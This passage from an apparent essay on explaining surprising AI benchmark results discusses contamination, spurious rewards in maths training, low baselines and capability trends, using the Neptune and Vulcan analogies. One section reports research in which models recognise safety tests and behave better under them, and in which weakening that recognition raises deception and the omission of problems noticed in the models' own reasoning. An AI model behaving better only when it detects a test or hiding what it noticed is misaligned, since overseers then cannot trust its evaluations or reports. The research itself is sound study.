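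Researchers can also contaminate the training data themselves. They add a random half of a benchmark's questions, with the answers, to a system's training data and compare its scores on the two halves. If the system gets 75% on the added half and 60% on the other, exposure added 15 points. This measures the strength of the cause without using the residual, as Triton's orbit did for Neptune. Inbal Magar and Roy Schwartz ran experiments of this kind in 2022 and found that language models sometimes memorised test examples without doing any better on them, so researchers can't conclude that a leak raised the score just by proving that it happened.

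### Better mathematics from random rewards

A dispute about reinforcement learning that began in 2025 shows how hard it can be to identify a cause even when researchers can run experiments. In reinforcement learning, a system produces several answers to a question, and a training program makes the rewarded answers more likely in future. In mathematics, the program normally rewards correct answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced this rule with others, including one that rewarded answers at random.

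The experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. Before the experiment's training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Answers rewarded | Gain (points) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ones | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| Those matching the system's own most common answer | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| Those matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5% |
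| A random half | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Any in the required format | 13.8 | 63.2% |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the expected gain from training on them was zero. The actual gain was 21.4 points, about seven standard errors, which is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The same training usually did not improve models from two other families, Llama and OLMo.

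The training method explains how random rewards could have any effect. It compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so random rewards should push the system in no particular direction. But the method also limits how far one round of training can move each token's probability, to about 20% above or below its old value. A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper limit of 1.02, because a probability can't exceed 1. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024, and the method then pushes it back. The limits therefore hold back rare choices more than common ones, so the system does more of what it already tended to do. When Shao and colleagues removed the limits, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although some runs improved by chance.

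This mechanism explains why training would strengthen an existing tendency, but not whether the tendency that raised the scores was a useful way of working or the recall of leaked answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that random rewards mainly change how varied a system's output is.

### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues favoured an explanation based on how the model worked through problems. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 61% of these answers right, compared with 28% of those without code. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6%.

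A quick calculation tests whether this habit is large enough. If the two success rates stayed the same and only the share of answers with code changed, the new score would be

(0.956 × 60.9%) + (0.044 × 28.0%) = 59.5%

That is a gain of 10 points, about half of what the researchers observed. The estimate is rough because the problems the system first solved in words may differ from the rest. Shao and colleagues tracked individual problems and found that, on average across the rewards, 58% of the gain came from problems where the system switched from words to code.

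They also produced the habit directly, much as other researchers add contamination on purpose. Making every answer begin "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so the habit helps only a system that is good at it. This is consistent with random rewards failing on Llama.

When Shao and colleagues restricted rewards to answers without Python, the gain from rewarding the right format disappeared, but rewarding wrong answers improved the system's MATH-500 score as much as before. Some other behaviour must therefore have contributed. They found one candidate in avoiding repetition, since rewarding the system only for not repeating itself also raised its score.

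### Signs of leaked questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued that the system was recalling leaked problems. They gave it the first 60% of each problem and checked whether it could complete the text word for word. A system that has never seen a problem should almost never manage this.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
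| AMC (a US competition) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (a harder US competition) | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets were released after the Qwen system, and it could no longer complete problems from them. It also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench. This evidence is close to the telescopic sighting of Neptune, because Wu and colleagues could have found it even if nobody had ever tried random rewards.

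The evidence shows that the problems leaked, but not how many points the leak added, because a system that remembers the end of a question may still have to work out the answer. Wu and colleagues therefore made a new test, using random numbers to generate arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps. They trained the same Qwen system on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step ones. Correct rewards improved its results steadily. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these faded on the ten-step ones. The researchers concluded that the cause was contamination rather than the system's strength in mathematics.

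That conclusion goes too far, because the new problems are not just newer than those in MATH-500 but also different in kind. They are long calculations with answers such as 8586.00036544592, whereas MATH-500 covers many kinds of mathematics and usually has short answers. Writing code might help with one set and not the other. Even a small change in style can matter, since Shao and colleagues saw the system stop using code when they reworded a question.

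AIME 2025 is a fairer comparison, since it contains new problems of the same kind as AIME 2024. Random rewards raised the score on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, the gains from all the rewards other than correct answers ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points. Contamination would produce this difference, but each exam has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points and the gap between 10.2 and 4.5 is less than two questions. Shao and colleagues also suggest that the newer problems were less like anything in the system's training, in which case a useful habit would help less, as would memorized answers.

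Shao and colleagues report that the system stays accurate when they change the numbers in familiar problems, which counts against simple recall of answers. In one example, it failed a MATH-500 question that asked it to convert 999 to base six, but it correctly converted 1,000, which was not in the test. A memorised answer would have produced the opposite result. But the system may still have learned the method from a leaked solution, in which case the habit and the contamination would not be fully separate causes.

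### A starting score that was too low

The third explanation is that the system could already score above 49.4% before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning, including the one on random rewards, and found that most reported starting scores much lower than those in official releases and standardised evaluations. In several, the system scored lower after training than it did elsewhere without that training.

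Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun the systems. They acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the official figures came from prompts with worked examples, which make a test easier. But Shao and colleagues' own experiments support the criticism. They tried five prompts on the untrained system and recorded both its score and the share of answers that the grading program could read.

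| Prompt | Score without training | Readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| From a study of reproducibility | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| From another training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The placeholder text added 19.4 points, nearly as much as random rewards did. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, asks whether this is "a feature or a bug". Readability explains little of the gain. If the program marked all unreadable answers wrong, the system got about 63% of its readable answers right under the default prompt. At that rate, making another 5.2% of answers readable would add only about three points.

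The placeholder text is not a fair baseline either. Nobody would normally use it, and Shao and colleagues report that randomly picked prompts do not always help. The two ordinary prompts, which scored in the low sixties, are a better baseline. Measured from 63.2%, the final score of 70.8% would be a gain of 7.6 points instead of 21.4, while the correct rewards would still have added 15.3. A proper comparison would use the same prompt before and after training. When the researchers did this with three of the prompts, the scores differed mostly before training and were similar afterwards.

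Other results suggest that starting scores for these systems are generally unreliable. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review an experiment in which a related system, Qwen2.5-7B, began at 4.82% on MATH-500, whereas Shao and colleagues recorded 41.6% for the same system. Gupta and Joshi also report that the way a program extracts the final answer can change scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

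### How much each explanation accounts for

The table compares the three explanations with the 21.4-point gain.

| Explanation | Separate evidence | Points it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of writing code | Researchers could switch it on with one sentence | 10 to 15 |
| Contamination | The system completed truncated problems word for word | Unknown |
| Low starting score | Other ordinary prompts gave higher scores without training | 6 to 14 |

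These amounts overlap, so they can't be added. A better prompt may raise the score by making the system write code, which may leave little for random rewards to improve. The low starting score explains why the gain looked so large, and the habit of writing code helps explain how random rewards could recover ability that the default prompt didn't bring out. Wu and colleagues partly agree. They found that the gains on MATH-500 largely brought the system up to the score it already reached without its standard chat format.

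Classified like the other residuals, the low starting score is a faulty test and the other two explanations are unmeasured causes. None of the three required changing the response law. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their summary to say that large gains on Qwen systems can occur without "genuine capability improvements".

Contamination is the hardest of the three to judge. It is certainly present in MATH-500, but that does not prove it caused the results, just as Pluto's presence in the outer solar system did not prove that it disturbed Uranus's orbit. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds a reason to doubt that leaked training questions are necessary. It describes using random rewards to train a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens, which could not trigger recall of any particular problem. The strings had a very different effect with an instruction to solve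 a mathematics problem than without one. The proposed explanation is that the instruction brings out useful behaviour and some of the random updates reinforce it.

The other experiments left unknown whether contamination is enough to cause the effect, but researchers could test this by planting it. OLMo's training data is public, so they can check whether it includes a benchmark. They could train one copy of OLMo with the MATH-500 problems and one without, and then train both with random rewards. If only the first copy improved, contamination would be enough to cause the effect. If neither improved, the case for a behavior peculiar to Qwen would be much stronger.

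### Signs that a system recognises a test

A system may do well on a safety test because it recognises the test and behaves better than it otherwise would. Behaviour alone can't show this, so researchers at Anthropic look for evidence in the system's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while producing each word.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes two methods of checking a model's internal activity for signs of test awareness. In the first, another AI model translates the activity into a short description, and a grader checks whether the description mentions a test. The second is a probe, which measures how closely the activity resembles a pattern associated with being tested. Anthropic finds the pattern by averaging the activity for prompts that mention a test and subtracting the average for similar prompts that don't.

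Anthropic applied the first method to simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, after removing those that openly mentioned evaluation. The system showed signs of recognising a test in 7.6% of its turns, and in most of these it wrote nothing about being tested. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns of real internal programming work, the same method found such signs in only seven, or 0.3%.

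The readings therefore contain some information about whether a conversation is a test. To find out whether recognising a test affects behaviour, Anthropic weakened the associated patterns in an early version of the system and repeated the simulated conversations. Bad behaviour increased moderately, and cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the system rose most. Deception rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with the patterns weakened, the system misbehaved less often than two earlier Claude systems did normally. Recognising tests may have improved its safety results, but it can't explain its whole advantage over those systems.

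Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports a similar experiment on 200 scenarios. Weakening the patterns again increased cooperation with misuse, and this time it also produced larger increases in deception and in leaving out important information. In many of these conversations, the system identified a problem in its written reasoning but did not mention it in its final answer. Anthropic tentatively concludes that recognising a test may make the system modestly more honest and thorough.

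Anthropic also compared simulated programming sessions with real ones. About 30% of the simulated sessions based on real work had probe readings at or below the median for real sessions. If the probe could not distinguish the two groups, the figure would be 50%. Readings therefore tend to be higher in the simulated sessions, but many fall within the range of real ones.

### Could the readings be mistaken?

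People who searched for Vulcan saw real dots and stars but misinterpreted them. Researchers could make the same kind of mistake with readings of a model's internal activity. The activity is a set of numbers, which one AI model has to turn into words before another classifies those words as referring to a test or not. Either model could introduce an error.

Watson and Swift's sightings of Vulcan seemed to confirm each other until they compared exact positions. Anthropic's two methods likewise agree only weakly on Claude Mythos Preview, and its researchers describe the probe as noisy. They have more confidence in conversations that both methods flagged, and publish four examples from the top 5% of probe readings. But if the methods were unrelated, about 5% of the conversations flagged by the other method would still fall in the probe's top 5%. A few examples of agreement are therefore weak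 confirmation unless the methods agree more often than that.

The comparison with real use is also limited because it relies on ordinary programming work, which is much calmer than a conversation about nuclear material or suicide. Anthropic warns that the signals might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. If they appeared in 3% of turns in such conversations, only about 60% of the signals in the simulated conversations would be related to those conversations being tests.

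Experiments that weaken the patterns are better evidence, because they show that changing the activity changes what the system does. To check that the effect was specific, Anthropic also weakened patterns unrelated to testing, such as one for the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. In Claude Mythos Preview, weakening these unrelated patterns had smaller effects or none that could be distinguished from chance. In Claude Opus 4.8, it also increased bad behaviour, though by less than weakening the targeted patterns did, and in one case it reduced the system's remarks about being tested by as much.

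Weakening any of the patterns made Claude Opus 4.8's output measurably worse, and a damaged system might well detect a problem in its reasoning but fail to report it. Part of the change may therefore come from damage rather than the loss of recognition. Only the increase beyond that caused by weakening the unrelated patterns is evidence about recognition, and even that is uncertain if weakening the targeted patterns does more damage.

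Anthropic is even more cautious about a related result. In around 5% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, translations of the model's internal activity mentioned a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output had. Early experiments gave the researchers some confidence that the translating model had not invented these mentions, but they do not trust the method to give a precise rate.

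## Whether a change predicts new results or only fits old ones

When evaluators can't observe a supposed cause separately, the way Galle observed Neptune, they can still ask whether the explanation predicts anything besides the result that prompted it. Le Verrier's explanation of Uranus's motion also predicted where astronomers would find a planet. If an evaluator explains a surprising score by saying that the system has a special talent for that test, the explanation predicts nothing else.

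### What makes a repair ad hoc

Philosophers call a change to a theory ad hoc (Latin for "for this") if someone makes it to solve a particular problem. Proposing Neptune was ad hoc in that sense, and in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, Worrall (2003) sees nothing wrong with it. A change is objectionable when it solves only the problem that prompted it, so nobody can test it in any other way.

To exclude such changes, the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that scientists may add an assumption to a theory only if it doesn't make the theory less testable. *Howson and Urbach vs Popper* (2018), a post on the website Conjectures and Refutations, quotes this rule to dispute a textbook's description of the assumption of Neptune as ad hoc. Adding Neptune made Newton's theory more testable, because astronomers could now check for a planet in a particular part of the sky.

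Popper traced his interest in such questions to the summer of 1919, when he began to wonder why Marxist history and psychoanalysis seemed so different from Newton's theory and relativity. He came to think that supporters of Marxist history and psychoanalysis could reconcile those theories with almost any observation.

Le Verrier's last defence of Vulcan breaks Popper's rule. After his 1876 prediction failed, he proposed a more steeply tilted orbit for the planet, which made transits rarer and gave astronomers fewer chances to prove him wrong. An evaluator would do the same by blaming a high score on leaked answers and then, after the system did equally well on fresh questions, saying that those must have leaked too.

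It is hard to say exactly what makes one theory more testable than another. Requiring the new theory to have all the consequences of the old one and some extra ones would rule out even the Neptune hypothesis, as Worrall explains, following the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum. The old assumptions implied that there were seven planets and the new ones implied eight, so each set had a consequence that the other lacked.

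Worrall addresses a similar problem by requiring the new theory to reproduce the old one's successes only approximately. Galileo's law says that a falling body accelerates at a constant rate, whereas in Newton's theory the acceleration grows slightly as the body nears the Earth. Over a fall of 56 metres, about the height of the Tower of Pisa, it grows by less than 0.002%. Newton's theory therefore matches Galileo's law wherever Galileo could have tested it, and also covers the planets. Likewise, a replacement for the ECI's response law would need to do about as well where the ECI already succeeds, and better somewhere else, but it wouldn't need to reproduce every ECI prediction exactly.

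### Lakatos's missing planet

McCarty's mailing-list post *Science* (1993) reproduces a story by the philosopher Imre Lakatos about an imaginary astronomer. A newly discovered planet strays from the path that Newton's theory predicts. The astronomer keeps the theory, proposes that an unseen planet is disturbing the first one, and calculates where that planet should be. Nobody finds it, even with a bigger telescope. The astronomer suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding it and sends up a satellite to detect the cloud. When the satellite finds nothing, the astronomer suggests that a magnetic field interfered with its instruments. Another satellite fails to find the field. Then either the astronomer proposes yet another cause, and the pattern continues, or everyone forgets the problem.

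Each proposal in the story satisfies Popper's rule because it predicts something that others can look for, but every prediction fails. Lakatos therefore judged a whole series of changes, which he called a research programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes this as a radical revision of Popper's views. In a progressive programme, the changes lead to new predictions, and some of these succeed. In a "regressive problem shift", as CCSU's *Imre Lakatos* calls it, the changes only make the theory fit results that are already known.

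The search for Vulcan went much like Lakatos's story. When astronomers couldn't find the planet, they proposed asteroids instead, and then dust. No step was absurd, but after fifty years the idea of unseen matter had led to no confirmed prediction about Mercury's surroundings.

Even so, scientists can't tell from a poor record what to believe instead. Lakatos (1968) distinguishes refuting a theory from rejecting it in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. Even if Mercury's orbit refuted Newton's law, he writes, "only Einstein's theory made us reject it". An evaluator can similarly admit that the ECI fails on some benchmarks and keep using it until another scale predicts scores better.

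### Neptune and Vulcan before anyone looked

For both Neptune and Vulcan, Le Verrier kept Newton's law and added an unseen mass. He was right to propose Neptune, so adding a hidden cause is not a mistake in itself.

Bamford (1989), in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, argues that the Neptune episode never put Newton's law in danger, though philosophers often describe it as a narrow escape. A failed prediction counts against a law only if there is good reason to believe the other assumptions behind the prediction. Before 1846, astronomers knew very little about the region beyond Uranus. They assumed for convenience that it contained no large planet, and they were unlikely to have found one by chance. It was therefore sensible for Le Verrier and Adams to suspect this weaker assumption, and they didn't need to be stubborn about Newton's law to do so. Bamford criticises Lakatos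 and others for thinking that theories are always under threat and that scientists need some dogmatism to preserve them.

By the same standard, unseen matter near the Sun was about as reasonable in 1859 as an unseen planet had been in 1845. Nobody had searched the area thoroughly, and the same reasoning had just succeeded with Neptune. A single bright planet was less plausible, as Le Verrier recognised. By 1908, decades of eclipse photographs had given astronomers good reason to think that no large planet was there, so the same kind of hypothesis had become less reasonable.

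Bamford also distinguishes believing a hypothesis from supposing it in order to investigate it. Le Verrier could have had good reason to calculate an unseen planet's position even if he had doubted that it existed, because astronomers could then look for it there. Likewise, an evaluator can start with contamination because it is easy to test for with new questions, even without thinking it is the most likely explanation. And if a developer hasn't published its training data, the assumption that no answers leaked into it is often as weak as the assumption that nothing lay beyond Uranus.

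### Why a known result could support relativity

Astronomers had known about Mercury's extra advance for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it with relativity, so his explanation, like Vulcan, fitted an old result. A theory can still gain support from an old result if it could not have accommodated a different one. In *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, Jefferys and Berger (1992) calculate how much support relativity gained from Mercury's advance.

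Jefferys and Berger take their observed value, 41.6 arcseconds per century with a standard deviation of 2.0, from a 1921 paper by Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who opposed relativity and still believed in rings of matter around the Sun. Relativity's prediction, as Poor reported it, was 42.9. The rival is Newton's theory with an adjustable addition, which could be a planet, a ring, a slightly flattened Sun or a changed exponent like Hall's. Any of these could produce a wide range of values. Jefferys and Berger represent that range with a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50 arcseconds, since a much larger effect would have visibly disturbed other planets.

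The calculation compares how much probability each theory gave to the value that astronomers observed. For a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the probability per arcsecond at a value x is

density = e^(−(x − m)² / 2s²) / (s × √(2π))

For relativity, m is 42.9 and s is 2.0, the error of observation. At 41.6, the density is 0.16. For the rival, m is 0 and s combines the 50 arcseconds of freedom with the error of observation:

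s = √(50² + 2²) = 50.04

The density at 41.6 is then 0.0056. Dividing the unrounded densities gives a Bayes factor of 28.6 in favour of relativity.

The data favor relativity because the rival's supporters, before the observation, had to spread their probability over everything from large advances to large retreats, so most of it fell on values far from the one observed. If they had set the extra advance to exactly 41.6 after seeing the data, the rival would have fit the data slightly better than relativity, with a density of 0.20, but they had no reason to choose that value beforehand.

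The figure of 50 is a rough judgement, so it is worth seeing what happens when the spread changes.

| Prior spread of the rival (arcseconds) | Evidence in favour of relativity |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17,000 to 1 |
| 20 | 69 to 1 |
| 42 | 27.8 to 1 |
| 50 | 28.6 to 1 |
| 100 | 44 to 1 |
| 500 | 203 to 1 |

With a small spread, the rival is close to Newton's original theory and makes an extra advance of 41.6 very unlikely, while a large spread gives too much probability to values that were not observed. The rival does best when its spread is close to the size of the observed effect, but the data still favor relativity by nearly 28 to 1. Jefferys and Berger also consider other curves, and find that the data favor relativity by at least 15 to 1 if the curve is symmetrical and falls away on both sides of zero.

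The assumption of symmetry favors relativity when the rival is Vulcan. A planet inside Mercury's orbit, in roughly the same plane, would make the perihelion advance rather than retreat. If we remove the negative half of the rival's curve, its density at 41.6 doubles and relativity's advantage falls from 28.6 to about 14. The calculation also treats 42.9 as the only value Einstein might have offered. His draft theory had given 18, and he counted that against it. Giving the draft and final theories equal weight would also reduce the advantage from 28.6 to about 14.

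A theory's probability after the evidence depends on both the Bayes factor and how plausible the theory was beforehand. Someone who gave relativity a 5% chance and the rival 95% would raise relativity to about 60% after a Bayes factor of 28.6. That is a large change, but it leaves room for doubt, which is partly why the eclipse measurements of 1919 were valuable.

The same calculation works for the system that should have scored 60% on a 100-question test but scored 75%, with a standard error of 4.9 points. Suppose an evaluator plants the test's answers in a similar system's training data and finds that they add 13 points. Contamination therefore predicts a residual of 13. Another evaluator proposes an unspecified talent, which could have produced a residual of almost any size, with a spread of 20 points around zero. The observed residual of 15 favours contamination by about 5 to 1. This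 advantage is smaller than relativity's because a test of 100 questions is noisy. The spread for the talent explanation is only about four times the standard error, compared with 25 times for Mercury. If the second evaluator had measured the talent separately and predicted 14 points, contamination would have had no advantage.

### A better fit with worse predictions

Jefferys and Berger illustrate the danger of adjustable numbers with Galileo's 1608 experiment. He rolled a ball down a slope from several heights and recorded seven measurements of how far it flew. A formula with seven adjustable numbers can match all seven exactly, but its predictions for greater heights are absurd. A simpler formula is slightly off on the seven measurements but predicts the distances from greater heights much better.

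Hardy and colleagues looked for this problem in AI benchmarks, using more than 4,000 systems from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They repeatedly drew small sets of questions from six benchmarks and tested six possible structures for the factors behind the answers. They used the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) to measure how well each structure fitted the data, and the AUC to measure how well it predicted results left out of the fit.

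| Structure | RMSEA (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Benchmark factors that depend on a general factor | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Benchmark factors that can correlate freely | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

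Each structure implies certain correlations between answers to different questions, and RMSEA measures how far these are from the actual ones. Zero is a perfect fit, and researchers have traditionally regarded anything up to 0.06 as a close fit.

RMSEA partly accounts for flexibility, because it averages the misfit over the degrees of freedom, which are the number of correlations minus the number of adjustable values in the structure. With 30 questions, five from each benchmark, there are 435 correlations. One general factor has 30 loadings, which leaves 405 degrees of freedom. Including a factor for each benchmark adds 30 more loadings and leaves 375, and letting the six benchmark factors correlate leaves 360. But RMSEA measures fit to the same data used to estimate the loadings.

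The AUC, which the ADeLe Team called AUROC, is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer that a method ranks correctly. The most flexible structure, in the last row, has the best fit but an AUC of only 0.77. The simpler structure, without correlations between benchmark factors, has an AUC of 0.95.

Hardy and colleagues also shuffled the questions so that the benchmark labels no longer meant anything, then refitted the structures. The flexible ones could still fit well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the factors correspond to the benchmarks' subjects.

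When Hardy and colleagues took the median over their repeated samples instead of the average, the gap in AUC widened, to 0.58 with the extra correlations and 0.91 without them. But the median size of the prediction errors was 0.24 for both structures. The extra correlations clearly made the predictions worse at ranking answers, but they did not always make the errors larger.

Good predictions don't prove that a structure is right either. The first structure in the table fits worst because it falsely assumes that performance on one benchmark is unrelated to performance on any other. Yet it matches the best AUC, probably because a system's answers on a benchmark predict its other answers on the same benchmark well, so the false assumption does little harm. The same assumption would badly hurt predictions of scores on a benchmark that the system had never taken. A structure should therefore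 be tested on a task where its distinctive assumption matters.

The structures implied a closer relationship than the scores showed between IFEval, which tests whether systems follow instructions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning from several pieces of information. Hardy and colleagues suspected that some training methods raise scores on one test and lower them on the other. In a further analysis, systems marked as trained to follow instructions were 1.82 units higher on the IFEval factor and 1.03 lower on the MuSR factor, although the second estimate was much less stable. This idea is more useful than another unnamed factor because developers could test it by training two copies of a system differently and comparing their scores on both tests. The existing evidence for it comes from the same leaderboard as the original pattern.

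### One factor by one test and several by another

Louis Yiven Zhu studied newer systems in *One Capability or Many?*, using scores that Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 96 configurations, each of which is a system at a particular reasoning or effort setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and banking procedures, and Zhu wanted to know whether these economic benchmarks measure an ability that the other eight don't.

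The structural test used parallel analysis, which compares the data with random tables, as Epoch AI did for Claudiness. A component's eigenvalue measures how much of the variation it carries, in units of one benchmark, so the eigenvalues for twelve benchmarks add up to 12. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 and the second was 0.91. In random tables of the same size, the second eigenvalue was below 1.57 in 95% of cases. Because 0.91 is below that cutoff, Zhu kept only one factor. Adjusting for release dates gave the same result, and there was no separate economic factor.

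When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks depended mainly on the same one. So did AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge, with a loading of 0.69, higher than those of two of the economic benchmarks. "Economic ability" would therefore be a doubtful name for the factor.

To test prediction, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and estimated its scores from the other eleven. One version used each system's average score on those eleven, and the other used three factors. Zhu divided the systems into five groups and predicted each group's scores using a fit to the other four. Error was the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores, with scores expressed in standard deviations.

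Using three factors reduced this error by a small amount, 0.037, with a 95% interval (0.019 to 0.055) that excludes zero. The typical miss fell from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations, which would be a drop from 7.1 to 6.5 points on a benchmark where systems' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points.

The two tests can disagree without either being faulty. Parallel analysis looks for a second factor large enough to stand out from noise, and 96 configurations produce a lot of noise. Its failure to find one is weak evidence against a small factor, just as a failed search with a small telescope is weak evidence against a faint planet. The predictive test can detect a weaker pattern because the pattern only has to slightly improve many predictions.

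However, the gain depends on the prediction method. It appeared with ridge regression, which takes a weighted sum of the factors and keeps the weights small to avoid overfitting, and with a similar linear method. Two tree-based methods, which split the systems into groups at thresholds such as "above 0.5 on the first factor", did worse with three factors than with the average score. Their errors rose by 0.23 and 0.18, around five or six times the gain from ridge regression.

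Tree-based methods usually need more data, and here they were less accurate than ridge regression even with the average score alone. Their failure is therefore only weak evidence that the extra factors contain nothing useful. But Zhu's original plan didn't specify a method, so the result is less secure than if Zhu had chosen ridge regression in advance.

### What a factor has to predict

Zhu's results support the claim that one average score misses some information, at least when the predictions come from linear methods, but they don't show that the missing information is an economic ability. Using three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks by an average of 0.048, more than the gain on the economic ones. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still available as predictors. Hiding all four together would be a harder test of whether economic work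 needs an additional ability.

The result doesn't show how many factors there are either. The gain was 0.021 with two factors, 0.037 with three, 0.058 with four and 0.059 with five. An analyst who had chosen any number of factors from two to five could have reported a successful prediction.

Some of the extra factors may not be abilities. If systems differ in only one ability but each benchmark has its own S-curve, scores on a hard benchmark and an easy one won't rise together in a straight line. A linear method can then use a second factor to fit the bend. When Zhu converted the percentage scores to logits, which straighten S-curves, the first factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5% to 91.8%. Much of what had looked like other factors therefore came from expressing the scores as percentages. Repeating the predictive test with logits would show how much of the gain remains,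 and so whether to add an ability or change the response law.

Held-out scores from one leaderboard are also only weak new evidence, because the same organisation had tested all the systems and the benchmarks already existed when Zhu analysed them. ADeLe's predictions for unseen tasks provide similar evidence. A prediction about a system that nobody has tested yet would be closer to Le Verrier's letter to Galle. For example, if Claudiness reflects something lasting in Anthropic's training, it should improve forecasts of how the next Claude system will score on a new agentic benchmark. An evaluator could publish two forecasts before the release, one based on general capability alone and one that also uses Claudiness, and then see which is more accurate.

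## Faster progress than the trend predicted: one residual, three explanations

In April 2026 Anthropic plotted the capability of its best systems against their release dates. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, was well above the straight line through the earlier ones. One possible cause of this residual was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, which could make later systems improve faster still. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for that kind of acceleration, so the company needed to know the residual's cause as well as its size.

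The capability figures come from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. It uses Epoch AI's method but adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks, so it covers about 300 systems and hundreds of tests. Anthropic gave the size of the residual nine days later, when it announced Claude Opus 4.7. A line through eight systems, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, within the margin of error.

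### A jump or a steeper trend

Anthropic also fitted one line to the systems before a chosen date and another to those after it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The 4.3 ratio deserves little weight because its later line depends on two systems released two months apart.

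One result above the trend can't show whether the trend has become steeper. After a single jump, results for new systems would follow a line parallel to the old one and about six points above it. If the slope had increased, the gap would keep growing.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had seven more months of results for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises these figures.

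The estimate depends partly on systems that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public systems alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, but argues that the internal ones rule it out. A later public system also makes the single jump less convincing. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, gives Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, an AECI of 179.4. A Japanese summary of Anthropic's figures, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Growth of 13.6 points a year from that system's release in June 2024 would give about 162 by November 2026, and a jump of six points would raise that to 168, still 11 short of Fable 5.2. The check is rough, since Anthropic may have refitted the index since April, but the gap above the trend seems to have grown from about 6 points to about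 17.

Progress may have both jumped and sped up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. The distinction matters because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, which a slope 1.63 times the old one would not reach.

### Human research

Anthropic at first credited its own researchers with the faster progress. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said the AI systems of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were commercially sensitive.

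Anthropic's other arguments are weaker. It pointed out that Mythos Preview could not have helped to build itself, which is true but leaves open how much its predecessors helped. Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, and found that the real contributions were smaller or of a different kind. But, as it acknowledged, it checked only positive claims, so it would have missed any contributions that people had overlooked.

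A single research advance would most naturally produce a jump, so explaining a gap that keeps growing takes a series of advances, or several that arrive together. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) similarly proposes that a recent acceleration at OpenAI came from fixing a two-year failure to scale up pretraining, the first stage of training, and then applying two years of ordinary human research at once. gw thinks other explanations have to account for the acceleration better than this one does.

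### New training methods

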